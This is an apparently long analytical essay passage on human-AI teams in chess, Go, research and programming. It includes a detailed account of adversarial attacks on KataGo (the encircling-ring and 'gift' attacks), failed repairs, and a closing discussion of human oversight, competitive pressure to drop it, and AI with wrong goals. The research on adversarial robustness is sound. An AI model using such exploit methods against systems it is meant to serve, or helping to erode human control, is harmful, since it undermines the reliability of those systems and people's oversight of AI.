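On these assumptions, a professional paired with AlphaGo would win fewer than one game in five against AlphaGo alone, and perhaps only one in a hundred. The table leaves out the effects of playing as a pair. A professional who doesn't understand AlphaGo's moves will probably make more mistakes than usual, and AlphaGo may set up positions that only it can play well.

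The effect of the mistakes would also depend on when they came. Shin and colleagues found that professionals lost the most through mistakes in the middle of the game, when groups of stones fight each other and there are still many possible moves. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point error might reduce the probability of winning by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. A person who plays half the moves makes decisions at every stage, including those where a small mistake decides the game.

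### What professionals learned from programs

Professional Go players have played better since AlphaGo appeared. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. No program took part in these games, so the players improved through learning, not by playing in a team with a program.

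Professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo win. In the 2020 study, the quality of their moves hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, then improved markedly. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves, but with Leela Zero anyone could try a different move and see the program's reply and its rating of the resulting position. Players who were doing military service and couldn't study with programs did not improve. This is useful evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because anything else that affected professional Go in those years should have affected these players too.

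Players improved partly by imitating the programs. Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, analysed 98,525 professional games with KataGo and found that players chose the same move as KataGo much more often after 2016, especially in the first 50 moves. But copying can't explain all of the improvement, because about 60% of the moves in the 2023 study differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

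Professionals also became better at finding new moves. The 2023 study identified the move in each game that first made it differ from every earlier game in the collection. Before 2016, these new moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points.

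The positions that KataGo misjudges badly are rare in ordinary professional openings, so they are unlikely to explain a rise across millions of moves.

What professionals have learned would make them only slightly better partners in Pair Go. Each member of a pair makes 15 of the first 60 moves. Improving each of those moves by 0.60 percentage points would save the team about 9 points, compared with the 188 lost over the whole game if the losses on each move are simply added up. Professionals lose the most in the middle of the game, and the 2020 study found no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140.

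## Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

KataGo, which researchers have used to grade millions of professional moves, can lose from a winning position to an opponent that beginners beat. Errors like this are the strongest argument for human control, because a person who catches one can save the game, while most good overrides gain at most a few hundredths of a point.

### The encircled group

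In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

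The attacker first sets up a small group that looks certain to die, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring, which usually decides the game. KataGo could normally escape by capturing the small group inside. But for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often that estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture.

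When KataGo searched more, the attacker succeeded less often, but still sometimes succeeded. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it simulates 128 lines of play per move.

| Lines KataGo simulated per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Simulating ten million lines takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. When tested on five positions from games it had lost, KataGo chose a losing move every time, even after simulating a billion lines in each.

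The attacker is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS and ranked as a novice.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

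### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). David Wu, KataGo's creator, had begun the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. KataGo then reliably beat the original attacker, but a version of the attacker with further training won 75% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines per move, and 56% when it simulated 65,536.

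Another attacker found a different error, leading KataGo to give up two stones that it expected to win back, even though the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' plain-language account, calls this the "gift attack". The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 lines per move, but far fewer when KataGo searched more.

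For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it when KataGo searched 65,536 lines. The repair also weakened KataGo by about 107 Elo points in ordinary play.

The third repair replaced the network's design. KataGo's network assesses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against this program, at a setting where the program played about as well as top professionals.

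KataGo's developer explained the difficulty in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, and they come in a huge number of varieties, differing in size, liberties and the stones inside. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Each attacker finds one or two weak spots and misses many others.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to the versions people use in 2026. Beating the old attackers wouldn't show that a newer version is safe, because the repaired versions in the study also beat them and were still vulnerable. To test a newer version, someone would have to train new attackers against it.

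### Fortresses and composed positions in chess

The best-known errors of chess programs involve fortresses, unbreakable defences that still cause trouble in correspondence and freestyle chess. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against four pawns, but the pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares. A person can see that Black can't make progress. A program tends to judge that Black is winning because of the extra pieces, and White can't claim a draw under the 50-move rule until each side has made 50 moves.

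In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested programs on 53 fortresses and Penrose-style positions. With 20 minutes for each position, Stockfish 15 got 57% right. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses, got 58%, a difference of about one position. With two minutes each, Stockfish got 42% and Crystal got 54%. On about 500 Lichess puzzles, Stockfish 15 solved 99.9% with 20 minutes each. Later versions of Stockfish are stronger and may score higher on the fortresses and Penrose-style positions.

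These scores exaggerate the danger in real games, because people composed or collected many of the positions specifically to confuse computers. A wrong evaluation also does no harm unless it leads to a wrong move. In one of the Penrose-style positions, AlphaZero's network wrongly predicted a win for White, but the error could not have led to a bad move because White's only two legal moves both draw. This kind of error would matter if a program with a winning position exchanged pieces into a fortress because it still evaluated its extra material as decisive.

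AlphaZero could learn to judge positions like these if it practised them. A quickly trained version got 4% of the 53 positions right, and 96% after it had started some of its training games from them. But as with KataGo, practice on known errors helped little with unfamiliar ones. When Zahavy and colleagues left the original Penrose position and its variations out of the training, AlphaZero got only 12% of those right.

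A person can sometimes help by directing the search. Zahavy and colleagues describe a study in which the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson found that Leela misjudged some fortresses even after simulating a million lines. Leela did better when he made it consider several moves and guided it through the stages of the position.

### When a veto would pay

Suppose a program's error would lose it a share r of its games, and that a person with a veto notices in time with probability d. Each rescue saves L points. The person also makes m mistaken vetoes per game, each costing l points. The veto pays if

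r × d × L > m × l

The Go studies did not measure how often rings decide ordinary games, so the first two rates in the table are invented. The other two are attackers' win rates against KataGo. The table assumes that the person notices 90% of the errors, that each rescue turns a loss into a win, and that a mistaken veto loses 0.05 of a point, as in the earlier override example.

| Opponent | Share of games lost to the error | Points saved per game | Mistaken vetoes that would cancel the gain |
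|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, error very rare | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1 in about 560 games |
| Ordinary, error less rare | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 in about 56 games |
| Attacker against the May 2024 network, 65,536 lines | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10 per game |
| Attacker against the original network, 10 million lines | 0.72 | 0.65 | 13 per game |

Against ordinary opponents, even very occasional interference would do more harm than the veto prevents. But the person could make several mistakes a game and still help if the opponent is deliberately playing for the program's error.

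In chess, a program that misses a fortress typically loses half a point. If that happened in one game in 1,000 and the person caught half the cases, the veto would save 0.00025 points a game. One mistaken veto in 200 games would cancel that gain if it lost 0.05 points on average. Here too, the veto would save more against an opponent who looks for the weakness. In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the program tried too hard to win.

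A mistaken veto in Go may lose much less than 0.05 of a point if the person uses it only to protect a ring when the program is far ahead. An unnecessary defensive move then gives up a few points of territory but rarely loses the game. An early version of KataGo survived one kind of attack more often than later, stronger versions. The researchers think the early version played more defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. If such a move loses only 0.001 of a point, the person can make one unnecessary veto every 11 games at the lowest error rate in the table and still break even.

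Even when a human veto works, the team may do no better than its stronger member alone. Amateurs can beat the attacking program by themselves, so they gain nothing from partnering with KataGo against it. The team would have an advantage against a mixture of opponents. If half the games were against top professionals and half against the attacker, KataGo would beat the professionals nearly every time but seldom beat the attacker. An amateur would do the reverse, so each would win about half their games. A team that played KataGo's moves except when a ring was in danger could win nearly all of them.

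Pelrine, by contrast, can beat both KataGo and most amateurs, but an amateur who recognised the trap might help KataGo beat him. Neither Go study tested a human-KataGo team against Pelrine or the attacking program.

### What the person has to notice in time

Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. None of the repaired versions met this standard, because an amateur could find a good defence almost every time in the positions that mattered.

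This definition makes the person's task easier than in a real game, because an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, whereas a real partner would have to recognise the moment. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The attacker began setting the trap on move 20 and started to surround the ring at about move 74. KataGo's last chance to save the ring came on move 189.

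The person would therefore have had more than 100 moves to notice the danger, but waiting until the capture looked imminent would have been too late. In a sample of games where KataGo simulated 1,600 lines per move, its last chance to prevent the capture came about six moves beforehand on average. With ten million lines per move, the last chance came about eight moves beforehand, because the attacker had won with better-hidden traps. The person would have to compare the liberties of the ring with those of the groups around it, and act while the program still showed a nearly certain win.

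A human partner would also need a reason to check the ring, and one who trusted the program's 99% win estimate would probably have had none. People had used KataGo for about three years before the attack became public, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the error.

Tseng and colleagues report that people find the different rings about equally easy to handle, and that someone who can defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all. Retraining did not give KataGo this advantage, which people have once they know about the trap.

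### Letting another program do the checking

A simple rule can replace the person if the error is already known. The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. They then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the rule covered only that error, and a new attacker trained against the protected version found the ring.

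A second program can help catch unknown errors only if it doesn't make the same ones. Players have used rings to beat several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, so adding one of these would not reliably remove the weakness. A second program might still stop an attack designed for KataGo alone, since the original attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But someone could train a new attacker against both programs in the team.

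Zahavy and colleagues deliberately tried to create useful differences between players. They trained ten AlphaZero players within a single network, with an extra input that selects which player's moves it produces. Nine players received a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the teammate most like them, while player 0 trained only to get good results. Together, the ten played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

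On puzzles, every player searched the position separately. The program then chose the player with the lowest evaluation among those whose evaluations were close to the highest, to reduce the risk of overconfidence. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when each player simulated 100 million lines. The "any player" column counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten found the answer.

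| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's choice | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortresses and Penrose-style positions | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| 15 difficult multi-move puzzles | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| 200 puzzles from a computer-chess forum | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| About 500 Lichess puzzles | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

Choosing between players helped most on the forum puzzles. On the fortresses, it did no better than player 0 alone, although other players had found some of the answers player 0 missed. The team selected players by their own evaluations, and a player that misjudges a fortress may be just as confident as one that judges it correctly. Stockfish 15, with 20 minutes per puzzle, solved more puzzles than the team in all four sets.

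The team also played AlphaZero from 74 lopsided openings, at about a tenth of a second per move. Player 0 led AlphaZero by 30 Elo points. The lead grew to 50 when the researchers chose the player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening. This shows that different players were better in different openings. But the researchers made the choice before the game and used hundreds of earlier games against the same opponent, which resembles a centaur's opening preparation more than a veto during play. When they let the program switch between players within a search, it did worse.

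Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* presents Zahavy and colleagues' work as a program taking over the centaur's old job of choosing between programs. The comparison is only partly right, because freestyle players compared programs designed by different people. Zahavy and colleagues' AI players are more likely to share errors, since they share one network and learned by the same basic method.

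A program can also check its own evaluations for contradictions. If a position has only one legal move, for example, its value should be the same before and after that move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela and Stockfish for logical consistency and found positions where Leela failed. A contradiction shows that at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. A person could then examine those positions and leave the rest of the game to the program.

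## Whether the record from chess and Go holds for other work

Records from chess and Go seldom include all three scores needed to test for synergy (the person's, the program's and the team's), but experiments on other kinds of work often do. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 such experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

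### What the experiments found

The researchers searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126. They kept only original experiments that reported all three scores in enough detail to compare them, which left 106 experiments from 74 papers. Many of these experiments tested several conditions or measured performance in several ways, so together they gave 370 comparisons. They excluded simulations, so the study that paired Maia with Leela would not have qualified.

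Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers converted each result to a number called Hedges' g:

g = J(M₁ − M₂)/s

Here M₁ is the team's average score, M₂ is the average score of whoever the team is compared with, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. A positive g means the team did better.

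| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

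If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average team above about 74% of people working alone. In a decision task, the participant picks from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, the participant produces something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

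The split by relative strength is clearest in a set of experiments that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI by itself. People identifying birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points above the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the override formula, such people would have a higher q, the probability that an override is right.

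How the researchers chose the baseline explains little of the overall loss. The better of two measured scores tends to be slightly too high as a baseline, because it often reflects some luck. But with 50 people in each group and no real difference between person and AI, this would lower g by only about 0.08.

A more serious limitation is that the results varied enormously, and chance explains very little of the variation. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular job. The tasks chosen for study may also differ from the work people use AI for in practice. The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy.

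The AI systems in those experiments now look old, and few were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The interval for this loss, −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the interval in the first analysis, so the loss has not clearly grown.

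Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Nakamura's match with Stockfish also lacked one, and this is evidently normal in research on generative AI. The automated method may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and describe this as a sanity check.

### How chess and Go fit

By this classification, choosing a chess move is a decision task, since the player picks from a fixed set of legal moves. The simulated teams' results also depended on relative strength, much as the experimental results did. Maia and Leela played better together than either did alone when they were about equally strong, but their practical managers stopped improving on Leela once it was far stronger than Maia. A grandmaster using a current version of Stockfish is in much the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, because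 the program is better at the task than the person.

The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 fit the 2024 meta-analysis less well. The two amateurs who won the first one were far weaker than their programs, so the meta-analysis suggests they should have weakened the programs' play. But they compared programs and divided the analysis between them, rather than only accepting or rejecting a finished recommendation. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams gained 0.22 on average, but with only four comparisons, the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

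*AutoAnalysis* gives this idea some support, since teams that divided the work showed more synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish a cause, because experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways too.

In one study of medical diagnosis, groups that combined doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases.

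However, pooling opinions has the same weakness as human control if one member is much better than the others. Suppose two doctors and an AI vote on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent. If each doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the majority is right 80.5% of the time, more often than any of them alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the majority is right only 88.9% of the time, because the doctors sometimes outvote the AI when it is right. Giving the AI's vote enough weight to avoid this loss would let it decide every case.

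### Cowen, Kasparov and Branwen

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He expected people who could work well with intelligent machines to prosper, whether or not they were experts. Kasparov's claim that a good process could beat both a strong player and a strong computer encouraged the same hope. Kirkus Reviews noted that Cowen was extrapolating from the "highly regularized environment" of chess and other games.

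Cowen also thought the best freestyle games might be too deep for any person or machine to evaluate. The errors that newer programs found in Jon Edwards's old correspondence games suggest otherwise. By December 2017, the blog Cowen co-writes had declared the age of the centaur over.

The writer Gwern Branwen drew the opposite lesson in a Reddit discussion reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018). Branwen argued that chess programs would inevitably keep improving, so the centaur could only be a temporary stage before the person became a "net liability". He estimated that this stage lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, and that it would have been shorter in chess if companies had not abandoned computer chess after Deep Blue. He called it very irresponsible to offer centaurs as a reason not to worry about unemployment.

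Kasparov wrote in 2010 that computers' superiority over people at chess "had always been just a matter of time". Unlike Branwen, he did not conclude that the human partner would eventually stop being useful too.

Branwen's estimate for chess is about right, since centaurs first competed with unattended programs in 2005 and had no measurable lead by 2017. His figure for Go is a guess, because the Wuzhen games did not test it. Calling people only a liability in Go is also too strong, because amateurs can still recognise the encircled groups that KataGo misjudges.

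Chess and Go can't establish how long human-AI teams will stay useful in other work. That depends on how quickly AI moves from rough equality with people to a large lead, which could take longer than in chess, or much less time. The ten-year maximum in the headline of avturchin's post may therefore not hold for other work.

One commenter objected that nobody can generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Branwen answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have done so either, when they liked the conclusion. This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't support his own pessimistic forecast, which also relies on games being a good guide to other work.

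### Four differences between games and other work

Most work lacks the fixed rules of board games, but the losses in the meta-analysis came from tasks such as spotting fake reviews, so they are not limited to games. However, about 85% of its comparisons involved choosing from a set of options, which is more like chess than most jobs are. Teams seemed to do better on open-ended work. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and generative AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, and chess teams also did best when people and programs were about equally strong. If AI becomes much better than people at open-ended work, the teams' advantage will probably shrink, as it did in chess.

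A chess program also has all the relevant facts, while an AI used for other work often lacks some. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but in one case in ten it lacks a fact that only its human partner knows, and it is right in only half of those cases. Alone, it is right in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5% of cases. If the person steps in only in the cases where the AI lacks a fact, and is right in 80% of them, the team is right 93.5% of the time. This is synergy, because the team does better than either would alone, even if the person is worse than the AI in all other cases.

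But the team could do even better, reaching 95%, if the person told the AI the missing fact and let it decide. Missing information is therefore a good reason to have people contribute, but a weaker reason to give them the final say. Giving them the final say makes more sense when they can't put what they know into words, or don't realise it matters until they see a bad recommendation.

The third difference is that chess players agree on what counts as success. After the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, the chess record applies less well to work without an agreed score, but only until people devise a reliable test for that work.

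People can still have good reasons to overrule an AI when the test of its performance omits something they care about. Choosing goals also differs from choosing moves, because nobody can say that an AI performs better until somebody has decided what it should achieve. A person can set the goal and leave the means to the AI.

Finally, a person may have to answer for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and say that it is then reasonable to measure augmentation. This is a sound argument for having a responsible person, but it doesn't show that this person improves the decisions. Someone who signs off work they can't judge provides little protection, even if their legal responsibility is clear.

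### Programming

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared software engineering to chess. He said that engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" that might be very brief, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. He recalled that a person checking a chess program's moves could once beat a program playing alone, until programs improved too much. The same month, Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had predicted that the job title of software engineer could disappear by the end of the year.

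Both men work for a company that sells such tools, and their statements are forecasts that the company's published figures don't test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That is strong evidence of augmentation if the code is as good as before, but it doesn't show what the AI would produce without the engineers. A test of the centaur phase would give the same projects to the AI alone and to engineers working with it, then compare the finished software.

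Software jobs could outlast the centaur phase, when human-AI teams write better software than AI alone, or end before it does, because employment depends on how much software people want as well as on who writes it best. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May Amodei was "changing the narrative" about job losses.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

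The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, ran two separate checking programs, and found no errors.

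Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes how the partners' roles changed. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the full problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The later steps relied on an area of mathematics in which he has little expertise, so he had no good basis for overruling Claude on them.

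This resembles the interactive analysis that Edwards and the best freestyle players used. But we would need a result for Claude working alone to judge whether the proof shows synergy. We can't tell from one success whether Claude would have found the same route with the same computing time and no guidance, or would never have started down it.

A bad human suggestion also does less harm in mathematics than in chess, where a player can't take back a losing move. A mathematician who sends an AI in the wrong direction wastes time but can abandon the idea, and Lean rejects any invalid step. The loss l from a bad override in the override formula is therefore small, so letting a person suggest many ideas can be worthwhile even if most are wrong. The same is true for programmers who can test a change and undo it, though tests catch fewer mistakes in software than Lean does in proofs. Human involvement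 is probably less harmful than the chess record suggests when people can check and reverse their decisions.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Move 37, a surprising move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, came to stand for AI going beyond human ideas. But AlphaGo found the move without a human partner, while Alpöge chose the direction of the proof.

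Many mathematicians want more from a proof than a correct result. In *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, Peyré (2026) accepts that AI can find proofs that would have escaped him, but says that someone has to ask the right questions and sense when two distant problems may be connected. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao wants his fellow mathematicians to give more credit for explaining proofs and less for finding them first. People choose these goals, but nothing prevents AI from becoming better than people at reaching them too. Three AI systems helped Rubinstein write his guide to the proof.

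### Why competitors may drop human control

If human control makes an AI system slower or less accurate, a company that removes it gains an advantage over those that keep it. A company may therefore remove control even when society as a whole would be better off keeping it. Suppose human review costs a company 2% of its yearly output. Without review, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that does harm worth 100 times that output, and review halves the chance. Review then prevents expected harm worth 0.0005 × 100 = 5% of output, which is more than it costs. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm, review saves it only 1% of output, so it has a financial reason to remove review.

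These figures are invented, and real evidence of the pressure is indirect. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Neither report shows that Anthropic removed a human check because a competitor had. Anthropic does say that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, and that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk of people losing control.

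As in chess, a veto that a person rarely uses weakens performance much less than having a person approve every decision. The benefit of control depends on whether the person would notice a problem in time, which is hard when the system reports high confidence, as KataGo did.

Average performance can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues cite reading medical scans and deciding on bail, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. Including a person in such work may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided the person prevents enough of the worst errors.

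Another reason for human control is that an AI system may pursue something its users don't want. Chess offers no evidence about this. A chess program is designed to win, which is also its human partner's goal, so a stronger program is a better partner. If an AI system has the wrong goal, greater strength makes it more dangerous, and its users may need an override that lowers its performance.

Chess players sometimes kept control after it stopped helping, but they were risking only a little prize money. A company that could lose its customers has more reason to give up control. Correspondence chess avoids this pressure by requiring a person to submit every move. Because the rule binds all players, none falls behind by following it.
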